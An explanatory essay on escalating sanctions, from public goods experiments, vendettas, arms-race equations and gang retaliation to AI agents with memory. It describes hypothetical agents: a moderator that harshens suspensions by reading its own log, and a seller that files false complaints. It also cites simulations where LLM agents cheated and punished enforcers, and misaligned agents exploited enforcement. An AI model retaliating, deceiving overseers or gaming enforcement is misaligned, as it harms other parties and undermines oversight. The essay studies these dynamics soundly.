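# Self-reinforcing sanctioning and escalation among AI agents with memory

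## What is sanctioning, and how could it feed on itself?

Sanctioning means penalising a fellow member of a group for breaking the group's norms. It becomes self-reinforcing when penalties cause further penalties, so that sanctions continue or get harsher for reasons that have little to do with the original offence. Blood feuds between families are a familiar human example. Something similar could happen among AI agents, which increasingly work in shared environments and keep records of what happened there. An agent that receives a penalty may retaliate. An agent that has issued many penalties may also read about them in its own notes and treat that record as grounds for issuing another.

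A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from habits such as brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everybody does this, but nobody does it because other people do. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people conform to a norm because they believe that others will conform and that others think they ought to.

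In the narrow sense that matters for feuds, a sanction, or punishment, is a penalty one agent imposes on another for what it did. Sociologists often use "sanction" more widely. The encyclopedia entry *Norms* includes rewards and expressions of disapproval as well as fines. Sanctions can also enforce bad norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which contributing to the group was wasteful, and punishment helped enforce that wasteful norm too.

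### The public goods game

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) gives an everyday example of the problem that norms and sanctions address. People like to picnic in a public park. Taking rubbish home is a nuisance, so each visitor is better off leaving it there, but if everyone does, the park is ruined for all of them.

The public goods game turns this into numbers. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the project's tokens by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including any who gave nothing. A player therefore earns:

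20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The group as a whole gets 1.6 from that token, a net gain of 0.6. Each player therefore earns most by keeping every token, whatever the others do, even though the group earns most when everyone contributes everything.

If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth, a free-rider, contributes nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays everyone 24. The three contributors earn 24 each, while the free-rider earns 44 because it also kept its original 20 tokens.

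Without punishment, groups of people usually slide towards free-riding. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 earlier experiments without punishment. Average contributions in the first rounds were between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment, but in the last round 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Pure selfishness does not explain this well, since selfish players would have given nothing from the start. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to contribute when others do, but prefer to give somewhat less than the others. If enough players aim a little below the average, the average falls, and they then aim below the new one.

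This is the main reason for wanting enforcement. Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of the game without punishment and ten rounds in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In groups that were reshuffled every round, the average contribution in the final round was 1.9 out of a possible 20 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. In groups that stayed together, it was 3.2 without punishment and 18.2 with it. Some sessions began with punishment and others ended with it, and contributions jumped as soon as punishment was introduced and dropped as soon as it was removed. Milder sanctions seem to do less. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* found this when it compared the two in the same four-player game.

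It is less clear how punishment achieves this. Raihani and Bshary (2019) point out in *Punishment* that a free-rider who contributes more after a fine may simply be following the other players, whose contributions are also high. In two-player studies that accounted for this, the fine itself had no additional effect on cheats. This objection doesn't apply to the sudden jumps in Fehr and Gächter's sessions, because they occurred when punishment became possible, before anyone had paid a fine under the new rules. The jumps are good evidence that the threat of punishment works, but much weaker evidence that being punished reforms a player. A cycle of sanctions would begin with the punished player's response.

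### What penalties cost

Costly punishment is a sanction that the punisher pays to impose. Pfattheicher and Keller used a common rate, at which each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. If each of the three contributors spends 3 tokens to punish the free-rider, who has 44, the free-rider loses 3 × 9 = 27 tokens and falls to 17. The contributors each fall from 24 to 21.

The fine of 27 tokens is more than enough to deter free-riding, which had gained the fourth player 12 tokens over contributing (44 against 32). But punishment also reduces the group's total from 116 to 80, the same amount four players would have held if nobody had contributed. The group benefits from punishing only if later rounds go better.

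The contributors have also overtaken the free-rider, going from 20 tokens behind to 4 ahead. Raihani and Bshary argue that punishers often want to get ahead of a rival, and a penalty that costs 3 tokens and takes 9 helps them do that whether or not the rival ever behaves better. A player who sees a fine as an act of rivalry has less reason to accept it.

Counter-punishment is a sanction aimed at someone because that person punished you. Fehr and Gächter's design made it nearly impossible. Players saw only the total fine against them, not who had imposed it, and in the fixed groups the computer shuffled the order in which it listed the other players each round. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) kept the four players, the 20 tokens and the 0.4 return, but added a third stage. In this stage, players learned how many points each of the others had assigned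 to them, and those who had received any could pay to punish the players responsible. Contributions then declined over time, much as they do with no punishment.

If the free-rider in the example spends 3 of its remaining 17 tokens to strike back at one contributor, the free-rider ends with 14 tokens and the contributor with 12.

| What happens | Free-rider | Contributor struck in return | Each of the other two | Group total |
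|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| One player free-rides | 44 | 24 | 24 | 116 |
| The three contributors punish | 17 | 21 | 21 | 80 |
| The free-rider strikes back at one | 14 | 12 | 21 | 68 |

The group is now worse off than if it had never tried to cooperate, and its poorest player contributed everything and helped enforce the norm.

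A vendetta is a series of counter-punishments between the same parties. *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012) describes its logic as "I punish you, because you punished me". The experiment made vendettas possible by following each public goods round with five rounds of punishment, in which everyone could see who had punished whom. Whether a vendetta grows or dies out depends on how much punishment each strike provokes. Each strike of 3 tokens destroys 12, three from the striker and nine from the target, so the vendetta in the example could not last long. One more strike from each side would leave the contributor with nothing and the free-rider with 2 tokens. In these games, the players' money limits how far a quarrel can go. An AI agent that can block another agent's account or report it to an administrator may lose almost nothing by doing so, in which case this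 limit would not apply.

Antisocial punishment is punishment of someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. The free-rider contributed nothing and punished someone who had contributed 20 tokens, so this was antisocial punishment as well as counter-punishment. An experimenter can identify antisocial punishment by comparing the two players' contributions, but identifying counter-punishment requires knowing why the punisher chose that target. In games where players cannot see who fined them, much of the revenge may therefore appear in the data only as antisocial punishment, and some of it may target people who had fined nobody.

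### Language-model agents and their memory

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A language-model agent is such a model set to choose actions over many steps, with a record of earlier steps available to it. The actions might be messages, searches, payments or changes to a file. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes one step of the cycle as two equations, which can be simplified to:

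action now = policy(input now, what the agent retrieves from memory, goals)

memory next = update(memory now, input now, action now, feedback)

The right-hand side of the first equation includes memory, and that of the second includes the agent's own action. So what an agent did yesterday can help determine what it does today. Du describes this as a feedback loop and warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

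Memory here means any record of earlier events that an agent can read when it acts. The simplest kind is visible history, the part of the past in the model's prompt. In an experiment with repeated rounds, the history length is the number of past rounds the agent sees. Because a prompt has limited room, many systems use a sliding window that keeps only the most recent turns. The agent therefore stops seeing an old quarrel once enough newer turns have replaced it in the window.

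Other systems condense older material into a summary, then later condense that summary. Du notes that each pass loses rare details. In Du's example, an instruction never to call a certain database directly survives the first summary but is gone by the third. A record of penalties would probably lose the circumstances of each case first, so "Suspended twice for late delivery, once during a network failure" could easily become "repeatedly suspended".

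A third kind is stored notes, which the agent keeps outside the prompt and searches when it needs them. These may be plain records of events or conclusions the agent has drawn from them, often called reflections. Reflections risk what Du calls self-reinforcing error. If an agent wrongly concludes that some piece of software always fails when called in a certain way, it stops calling the software that way and never sees the successful call that would correct the mistake. Similarly, an agent that has noted "agent 14 cooperates only under threat" and then threatens agent 14 every time never learns whether agent 14 would cooperate without a threat.

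Surveys of the field define memory more broadly. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) includes information held in a model's weights or internal states, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) lists memory in the weights as one of its main types. Sanctions are easier to deal with when they are recorded in writing, because an overseer can read, edit or delete a log of penalties. Du observes that information stored in weights is hard to audit and remove.

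### Two loops

A hypothetical agent moderates an online marketplace where other companies' agents post offers. It can suspend accounts, and it records each suspension in a log that it reads before every decision. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, a selling agent posts the same offer twice, against the rules, and the moderator suspends it for an hour each time. On Friday the seller posts an offer with a vague delivery date. The moderator would have let that pass on Monday, but now it reads three suspensions in its log, concludes that short suspensions do not work on this seller, and suspends it for a full day. When the next doubtful offer arrives, the moderator will read four suspensions in its log, the most recent a long one.

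This is an own-record loop, a form of feedback in which an agent's past sanctions make its further sanctions harsher or more likely. The seller has never done anything to the moderator.

Suppose instead that the seller answers Monday's suspension by filing false complaints about the moderator, which reduce the moderator's authority. The moderator suspends the seller for the complaints, and the seller files more. This is a retaliation loop, in which a sanction provokes a sanction in return. Language-model agents have already shown some sign of this. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes simulations by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which prompts made the agents highly bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, the agents cheated almost universally and punished those who punished cheating. Because the experimenters had asked for vengefulness, this is evidence that such agents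 can retaliate against enforcers, but little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

The two loops need different conditions. Retaliation requires two parties that can hurt each other, and the one penalized must know or guess who did it. The own-record loop requires only one punisher with a memory. If the marketplace's owner made the moderator immune to complaints, the retaliation loop would stop but the own-record loop would continue. Erasing the moderator's log would stop the own-record loop but could leave the retaliation loop running, because the seller may have a memory too. In practice the loops could also feed each other, because a moderator that suspends a seller for complaining adds another entry to its log.

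The own-record loop is hard to judge because designers often want harsher penalties for repeat offenders, since a moderator that kept no record of past offences would be easy to exploit. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied enforcement in three simulated environments, motivated by cases such as marketing agents that post misleading content because they compete for attention. Misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over their competitors. The mechanisms that resisted exploitation kept a running estimate of each agent's reliability and escalated the penalties for repeated misbehaviour.

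The first three entries in the marketplace log record real breaches by the seller, but the fourth reflects a vague delivery date and, mostly, the moderator's reading of the first three. If the moderator later counts four offences, it counts its own suspicion as evidence against the seller. To test whether the log made the fourth penalty more severe, a second moderator could be given the same Friday offer and the full facts of the seller's conduct, but not the earlier penalties. The seller's behaviour would account for the severity if the second moderator also imposed a day's suspension, but the log would be the cause if it let the offer pass.

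## When does a cycle of sanctions grow, and when does it fade?

The marketplace moderator's log and the seller's false complaints both push sanctions upwards, but neither necessarily causes runaway escalation. A quarrel dies out if each penalty provokes a smaller one, and grows until something stops it if each provokes a larger one. A small model illustrates the boundary between these outcomes, using invented numbers that do not describe any particular agents.

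### A model with two parameters

Two agents meet in rounds. Let x(t) be the amount by which the first agent sanctions the second in round t, and y(t) the amount by which the second sanctions the first. The unit could be an hour of suspension or a token of fine. Both agents follow the same rule:

x(t+1) = u + a·x(t) + b·y(t)

y(t+1) = u + a·y(t) + b·x(t)

Here u is fresh provocation, meaning the sanctions agents would impose anyway because somebody has just broken a norm or made a mistake. The number b measures how strongly agents respond to sanctions they receive, which is the strength of the retaliation loop. The number a measures how strongly an agent's own past sanctions lead it to sanction again. If a is 0.3, an agent that imposed 10 points last round imposes 3 points this round because of its own record alone.

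Adding the two lines gives the total:

x(t+1) + y(t+1) = 2u + (a + b)·[x(t) + y(t)]

So when there is no fresh provocation, each round multiplies total sanctioning by a + b. This factor is the gain. Suppose the first agent imposes a single point in round 0 and nothing new happens after that. The total in round t is then (a + b) to the power t. If the gain is below 1, the whole quarrel adds up to

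1 + (a + b) + (a + b)² + … = 1 / (1 − a − b)

| Own record (a) | Response (b) | Gain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Whole quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 2 points |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 2.59 | no limit |

In the first two rows, the agents retaliate equally strongly. A modest pull from their own records multiplies the quarrel's total points by two and a half, though the quarrel still ends. In the third row, the quarrel grows by 10% a round and doubles about every seven rounds. Retaliation alone, with b at 0.6, would have stopped after 2.5 points, and the own-record loop alone, with a at 0.5, would have stopped after 2. An own-record loop can therefore make a cycle grow when it would fade under retaliation alone.

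The total also climbs steeply as the gain approaches the boundary at 1. A gain of 0.9 turns one point into 10, a gain of 0.95 turns it into 20, and a gain of 0.99 turns it into 100. Somebody watching a system with a gain of 0.95 would see every quarrel end eventually and might reasonably conclude that the system was safe, even though a small change to the agents' memory could push the gain past 1.

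The total depends only on the sum of a and b, so it can't show which loop is stronger, but the difference between the two agents can. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that each round multiplies x − y by a − b. If retaliation is the stronger loop, a − b is negative and the two agents alternate as the harsher one. If the loop through each agent's own record is stronger, the agent that started out harsher stays harsher while the gap closes.

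Real agents will rarely be so alike. If the first has parameters a₁ and b₁ and the second a₂ and b₂, with both a's below 1, a quarrel fades when

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) > b₁·b₂

Suppose the moderator and the seller both respond to sanctions with b = 0.6, but only the moderator keeps a record. At a₁ = 0.6, the left side is 0.4, the right side is 0.36, and the quarrel fades. At a₁ = 0.7, the left side drops to 0.3 and the quarrel grows, so one agent's record can be enough to make a quarrel escalate.

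### Tit-for-tat and the cost of a mistake

If agents return exactly what they receive, b = 1, and with no pull from their own records the gain is exactly 1. Tit-for-tat works this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The only penalty in this game is to defect.

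Two such players cooperate indefinitely if neither makes a mistake. Suppose player A accidentally defects in round 5. In round 6, B copies the defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 7, they swap roles. They keep alternating, so the single error leads to one defection in every round for the rest of the game.

A second mistake can end the quarrel or make it worse. If the player who was due to defect cooperates by accident, both are cooperating again. If the player who was due to cooperate defects, both then defect every round until a further mistake. To see where this leads, let e be the chance that a player's move comes out wrong, and p the chance that B cooperates in the current round. The chance that A cooperates in the next round is

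(1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)·(p − ½)

The gap between the cooperation rate and 50% is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e each round. With a 1% error rate, cooperation falls to about 75% by round 34 and 57% by round 100, and it settles at 50%, the same rate as if both players chose by coin toss. Rarer mistakes slow the decline, but cooperation still settles at 50%. In the linear model, a gain of exactly 1 with steady fresh provocation would make sanctions climb forever. Here they level off because a player can do nothing worse than defect, and because some mistakes turn an intended defection into cooperation. Versions of tit-for-tat that sometimes leave a defection unpunished avoid the decline in cooperation.

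Grim trigger is far less forgiving. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. If two such players meet and A defects by mistake, B defects from the next round on, and A from the round after that. If each player errs 1% of the time, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. A grim-trigger player keeps punishing because it remembers the other's offence, but a log of actions alone could not distinguish it from a player responding to its own record with a = 1, which also never stops punishing once it has started.

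### People who try to return an equal push

Exact reciprocity keeps the gain at 1, so any tendency to hit back slightly too hard takes it above 1. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested whether people have such a tendency. Six pairs of volunteers took part, each person resting their left index finger in a moulded support under a small lever. A motor began each trial by pressing one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds. The experimenters told each person to apply the force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told.

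The forces rose in every pair, by an average of 3.2 newtons over eight turns, or 38% a turn. These figures are consistent, since eight successive increases of 38% take 0.25 newtons to about 3.3. In the model, the instruction corresponds to b = 1 and the behaviour to b ≈ 1.38, so the escalation does not require an own-record loop.

To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested 12 more people individually. A motor pressed each person's left finger, and the person tried to reproduce the force. People consistently pushed too hard with their right finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. This is probably because the brain predicts the sensations that the body's own movements will cause and weakens them, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. Each partner in a shoving match can therefore sincerely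 believe that the other pushed harder.

This mechanism depends on having a body, so it gives no reason to expect the same bias in software such as a language model. But the arithmetic applies to any agent that counts the penalties it imposes as lighter than those it receives, whatever the cause.

Later work found that the escalation levels off. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) started exchanges at between 2 and 10 newtons. People working alone with a robot returned too much force when it was below 2 newtons and too little when it was above. As this predicts, large forces shrank towards a middling level in sixteen pairs separated by a curtain. Shergill's pairs had started well below that level and climbed to roughly the same point. So b was above 1 for small pushes and below 1 for large ones, and measuring it only at the start would have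 wrongly suggested that the force would keep growing.

The result changed again when Takagi and colleagues had another 15 pairs sit face to face. In 11 pairs, both partners returned much less force than they received, so the force quickly faded. In the other four, neither partner did this. The researchers could not say whether gaze, physical closeness or something else was responsible.

Retaliation can also occur without escalating. McCurry, Donaldson and May (2025), in *Men’s impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour*, describe a game in which two people who know each other race to press a button, and the winner chooses how loud a blast of noise the loser hears, on a scale from 1 to 8. *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict* reports that when romantic couples played this game, the loudness of each blast had a correlation of 0.44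 with the loudness of the next, but loudness did not rise over the session. The correlation is not an estimate of b, partly because some couples were louder than others throughout. Still, a gain below 1 would produce this pattern, and the top of the scale would also limit any growth.

### Arms races

The idea of writing a quarrel as two coupled equations goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began modelling the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in World War I. His equations, as *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* sets them out, are:

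dx/dt = k·y − α·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − β·y + h

Here x and y are the armaments of two nations, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. k and l measure how strongly each nation responds to the other's weapons, α and β measure the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own weapons, and g and h are standing grievances. The arms race stabilizes if αβ is greater than kl and keeps escalating if αβ is smaller.

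Richardson's model is nearly the sanctioning model in continuous time. His k corresponds to b, his g to u, and his fatigue term α to 1 − a. A nation's existing arms slow its further arming, whereas an agent's existing record of sanctions encourages more, so an own-record loop has the same effect as reducing fatigue. At a = 1 there is no fatigue, and any retaliation by both sides makes the quarrel grow.

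Richardson tested his equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He treated the two opposing alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary, as equal in size. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the points lay close to a straight line, though there were only four of them. The line reaches zero increase at a total of about £195 million, and its slope of 0.73 a year is an estimate of k − α. Spending above £195 million slightly more than doubled each year, from about £4 million to £94 million over the period.

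The same growth could also have come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry that lobbies for more orders. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that such pressures can make budgets grow exponentially without any reaction to the rival. This is why a and b are hard to tell apart when one can see only the total. Later studies tried to separate them by checking whether one country's spending predicts the other's. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. By contrast, a country's own spending in the previous period is typically a very strong predictor of its current spending.

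Richardson also considered nations that respond only to the gap between their rival's arms and their own. In his equations, such a rivalry always settles down, because a nation that has caught up has nothing left to respond to. He thought rivalry had some effect but could not fully explain how nations behave, since arms races do happen.

### Retaliation between gangs

Sanctions usually come as separate events, such as a suspension or a complaint, and not as a smoothly changing quantity. A Hawkes process is a standard model for events that trigger further events. It starts with a background rate μ, at which events happen for no recent reason. Every event then raises the rate for a while, and the effect fades. In one common version,

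rate now = μ + sum over past events of θ·ω·e^(−ω × time since the event)

where ω sets how fast the effect fades and θ is the number of further events that one event triggers on average. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) calls this average the branching ratio. Below 1, every chain of events dies out. Above 1, a chain has some chance of growing without limit. Below 1, the branching ratio also equals the share of all events that earlier events triggered. The two-agent model agrees: with a gain of 0.8, a single point of provocation led to 5 points in all, and 4 of those 5 were reactions.

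The branching ratio counts everything an event triggers, however much later, so the length of an agent's log matters. Suppose an agent sees its last five sanctions and each adds 0.06 to the next one, for a total own-record pull of 0.3. If the agent saw its last ten, with the same weight on each, the total would rise to 0.6. With b at 0.5, the cycle would go from fading to growing, even though the agent's reaction to any single entry had not changed. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models weigh their records in anything like this way.

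*Gang Rivalry Dynamics via Coupled Point Process Networks* (Short, Mohler and colleagues, 2014) applies a model of this family to 349 assaults, robberies and homicides over 1,044 days among 33 gangs in and around Hollenbeck, a district of Los Angeles. In the model, an attack by one gang on another raises the rate at which the victims attack back, and a ratio also called b sets the strength of this effect. Random violence develops into lasting rivalries when b is above 1 but not when it is below 1.

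Their first fit failed because the first 300 days had more violence than the model could account for. They then let the background rate change partway through, dropped seven nearly inactive gangs and divided the rest into four groups. The estimates of b for the groups were 0.35, 0.56, 0.68 and 0.95. In the simple model, one attack would lead to a total of about 1.5 attacks, including the first, when b is 0.35, and 20 when b is 0.95. The uncertainties are large, so the true value for the group with the highest estimate could be 1 or higher.

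Brantingham, Yuan and Herz (2020) found much less contagion in a different part of the city. In *Is Gang Violent Crime More Contagious than Non-Gang Violent Crime?*, they analysed 3,145 assaults and homicides in South Los Angeles in 2016. When they modelled gang crimes separately, every 100 triggered about 28 more, compared with 12 for other violent crimes. When they modelled both kinds together, the figures were 16 and 11, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They estimated that about 84% of the gang crimes were not triggered by an earlier crime.

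Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how long an attack's effect lasts in each model. In Short's fits it lasts for months, while Brantingham and colleagues found that 90% of triggered gang crimes occurred within a week. When the modeled effect is long, attacks that stem from a standing hatred or a violent summer can easily be misread as a chain of reprisals.

Neither study measured a and b separately. Short and colleagues mention that a gang may try to repeat a successful attack and give a term for this, but leave it out of their analysis. Gravel, Valasik and colleagues (2023), in *Rivalries, reputation, retaliation, and repetition*, did distinguish the two, using three years of conflicts between gangs in a region of Los Angeles. Retaliation helped predict who would attack whom, but established rivalries and inertia, a gang's tendency to keep attacking the same group, predicted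 it better. Inertia is the closest human parallel to an own-record loop, and the result suggests that a can matter more than b even where revenge is the obvious explanation. But inertia could also come from living next door to the victims or from an old grudge, and neither requires a gang to treat its past attacks as a reason for new ones.

### Where the model stops working

The linear equations allow sanctions to grow forever, but in practice growth always has a limit. In the public goods game, a vendetta ends when the players run out of tokens. Short's model includes a ceiling because gangs have finite resources and the police intervene. But if the gain is above 1 at low levels, a quarrel can escalate to the ceiling and stay there, with two agents permanently blocking each other's accounts.

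Thresholds cause a different problem. A moderator might ignore its log until it holds three suspensions and then start issuing full-day suspensions. Its gain would seem harmless if measured only in small quarrels, but those measurements would not show how it responds after the third suspension. In the force-matching experiments, the gain changed in the opposite direction, falling as the forces rose.

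Two agents in the model can punish only each other, but in a larger group a quarrel can spread or draw attention away from other quarrels. Suppose that every agent responds to all the sanctions it sees, whoever the target was, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. Two such agents have a gain of 0.7. With three agents, each responds to two others, so the gain is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 and the quarrel grows. Smith notes that, similarly, three nations in an arms race can be unstable together even if every pair is stable. In Short's model of gangs, by contrast, a gang that has just been attacked concentrates on the attacker and becomes less likely to attack anyone else.

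The most serious omission is foresight. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, observes that Richardson's models contain no choices, and Richardson said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". An agent that does stop to think may hold back because it expects a reply. A fierce reputation could therefore prevent some quarrels from starting, so that a high b goes with a low u. In Fehr and Gächter's sessions, the threat of fines was enough to raise contributions. An estimate of b based only on quarrels that broke out would leave out those that fear of retaliation prevented.

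## When do people's punishments turn into vendettas?

How strongly people retaliate depends a great deal on what the rules allow. Fehr and Gächter's players could not tell who had fined them, which kept retaliation close to zero. Fines worked well under those conditions. By Nikiforakis's count, 89% of the players fined in fixed groups contributed more afterwards. When later experimenters let fined players retaliate, much of the benefit disappeared. Long vendettas were uncommon in most of these games. Much of the loss came from players who stopped punishing free-riders, apparently because they feared retaliation.

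### One chance to reply

In the main sessions that Nikiforakis reported in 2004, 60 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which a fined player could fine back. A comparison group of 24 other students could fine others but not fine back.

In groups that stayed together, the average contribution was 14.8 tokens out of 20 when players could not reply to punishment, 8.4 when they could, and 3.5 when there was no punishment. Contributions in the groups that could reply fell steeply from about 12 tokens at the start, and by the last round 54% of players gave nothing. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave everything in the last round.

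Most fines went unanswered. Of the 91 fines in the fixed groups, 30% drew a reply, and about 85% of those replies were at least as large as the original fine. In groups reshuffled every round, 25% of 136 fines drew a reply. The published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also puts the overall share at about a quarter. Counting unanswered fines as zero, the average reply was very roughly 0.3 times the size of the fine. With b at 0.3 and no own-record loop, one point of punishment leads to about 1.4 points in all. These quarrels would have faded quickly even if players had been able to continue them, provided later replies were no stronger than the first.

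Cooperation collapsed anyway, because players did little to defend it. They used only about one in eight of their chances to fine someone, a lower rate than in Fehr and Gächter's sessions, even though there was far more free-riding to punish. Fines also had less effect. Only 30% of the players fined in fixed groups gave more afterwards, although the average fine was larger than in Fehr and Gächter's sessions. Nikiforakis suggests that players noticed how few people were willing to punish and concluded that cooperation would fail.

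In one group, three players gave all 20 tokens for most of the game, while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three punished very little, and from round 7 they cut their contributions sharply. In another group, one player assigned 77 punishment points over the ten rounds but failed to raise the others' contributions, and eventually gave less too.

### Several chances to reply

In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) tried to isolate the effect of revenge. They had 120 students in Rennes play 20 rounds of a game in fixed groups of four. The versions of the game differed in what players learned about earlier punishments before they could punish again. The computer relabelled the players every round, which made it hard to carry a grudge between rounds.

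| Version | Chances to punish per round | What players learned between chances | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | – | 15.5 |
| No Revenge | 2 | Who punished the others, but not who punished them | 16.2 |
| Full Information | 2 | Who punished whom | 10.6 |
| Revenge Only | 2 | Who punished them | 7.2 |
| Six Stage | 5 | Who punished whom | 9.9 |

Contributions in Revenge Only were less than half those in the Baseline. Players in Revenge Only earned an average of 19.9 tokens a round, almost exactly what they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain because each version had only six groups, and contributions in the Revenge Only groups ranged from about 2 tokens to 16.

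Punishers seem to have learned from revenge to hold back. In the Revenge Only condition, each point of counter-punishment that a heavy punisher received was associated with about half a point less punishment from that player in the next round. The punishers who cut back in this way had mostly been punishing free-riders.

Players earned the least in the version with five chances to punish. Their average earnings stayed below 20 tokens throughout the session and were negative in the early rounds. Players received 4.1 punishment points per round, enough to wipe out 41% of their earnings from the contribution stage, compared with 1.5 points in the Baseline. Of the 4.1 points, 1.6 came at the first chance and about 0.5 at the second. The number stopped falling after that, and nearly 0.8 came at the last chance.

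Some of the later points were not replies. If they all had been, a gain well below 1 would have made them shrink at each stage. The rules made it cheaper to punish in small instalments than all at once, and some players seem to have saved their penalties for the last stage, when nobody could retaliate.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe two exchanges that they call escalating. In the first, a player who had contributed 12 tokens punished one who had contributed nothing, and the two then took turns, assigning 5, 1, 3, 2 and 2 points. In the second, a player who had contributed 15 tokens punished one who had contributed 5, and they assigned 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2 points. The punishments didn't grow much in either exchange, but the losses were large because the players kept punishing each other at about the same level until the round ended, as happens when the gain is close to 1.

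### When players decide how long a quarrel lasts

In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) describe an experiment in which players determined how long punishment went on. A new stage opened as long as somebody had punished in the previous one and still had money to spend on punishing. Players recognised the danger of feuds and mostly avoided them by not punishing. According to Fehl and colleagues, only about 7% of the groups went through enough stages for a vendetta to be possible. When a feud could carry over from one round to the next, players punished free-riders much less, and cooperation and earnings fell further and further behind those of groups in which nobody could take revenge.

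That game lasted ten rounds, which may be too few for punishment to repay its cost. Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found that when the game lasted 50 rounds, groups with anonymous punishment eventually earned more than groups without it. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether this still holds when people can take revenge. In the experiment, 120 students in Melbourne played 30 rounds, with ten groups in each of three versions. In the open version, players kept the same identifying number throughout, so they could retaliate in a later round, and a single round could in principle run to 34 punishment stages.

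| Version | Contribution, rounds 1–15 → 16–30 | Punishment points per player | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.9 → 4.5 | – | 23.5 → 22.7 |
| Anonymous, one chance | 12.3 → 14.8 | 0.96 → 0.29 | 23.6 → 27.7 |
| Open, repeated chances | 12.7 → 12.5 | 1.05 → 0.80 | 23.5 → 24.3 |

With anonymous punishment, players learned to contribute and then needed few fines, so earnings rose. In the open version, contributions were more than twice as high as without punishment, but players spent nearly all the gain on punishing one another. In the second half, their earnings did not differ significantly from those of groups without punishment. They did not differ significantly from those of the anonymous groups either, because there were only ten groups per version and the groups varied widely. The experiment therefore gives no sign that open punishment raises earnings in the long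 run, but it doesn't rule this out.

About 41% of the points in the open version were assigned after the first punishment stage. If all of those were replies, and none of the points in the first stage were, the average gain would be about 0.4. Both assumptions are doubtful, because players could delay a fine for free-riding to a later stage or take revenge in the first stage of the next round. Groups also differed widely. Engelmann and Nikiforakis attribute the high level of punishment mostly to two of the ten groups, whose members had long feuds that peaked in rounds 20 to 23. Most groups can therefore have a gain well below 1 while a few have a gain near or above 1.

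### Who starts a vendetta

Fehl and colleagues found many more vendettas. They had 96 students play in groups of four and 42 in pairs. Players chose whether to contribute 1 euro or nothing, then had five rounds in which they could punish one another. After those rounds they changed partners and never met the old ones again. The researchers counted a vendetta whenever one player punished another, the other punished back, and the first punished again.

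There were 71 vendettas among the groups of four and 12 among the pairs, or 0.99 per group and 0.11 per pair each time the game was played. Most of this difference arises because a group of four contains six pairs of players, each of which could start its own vendetta. Per pair of players, the rate in groups was about 0.16, only one and a half times the rate among people who played in twos.

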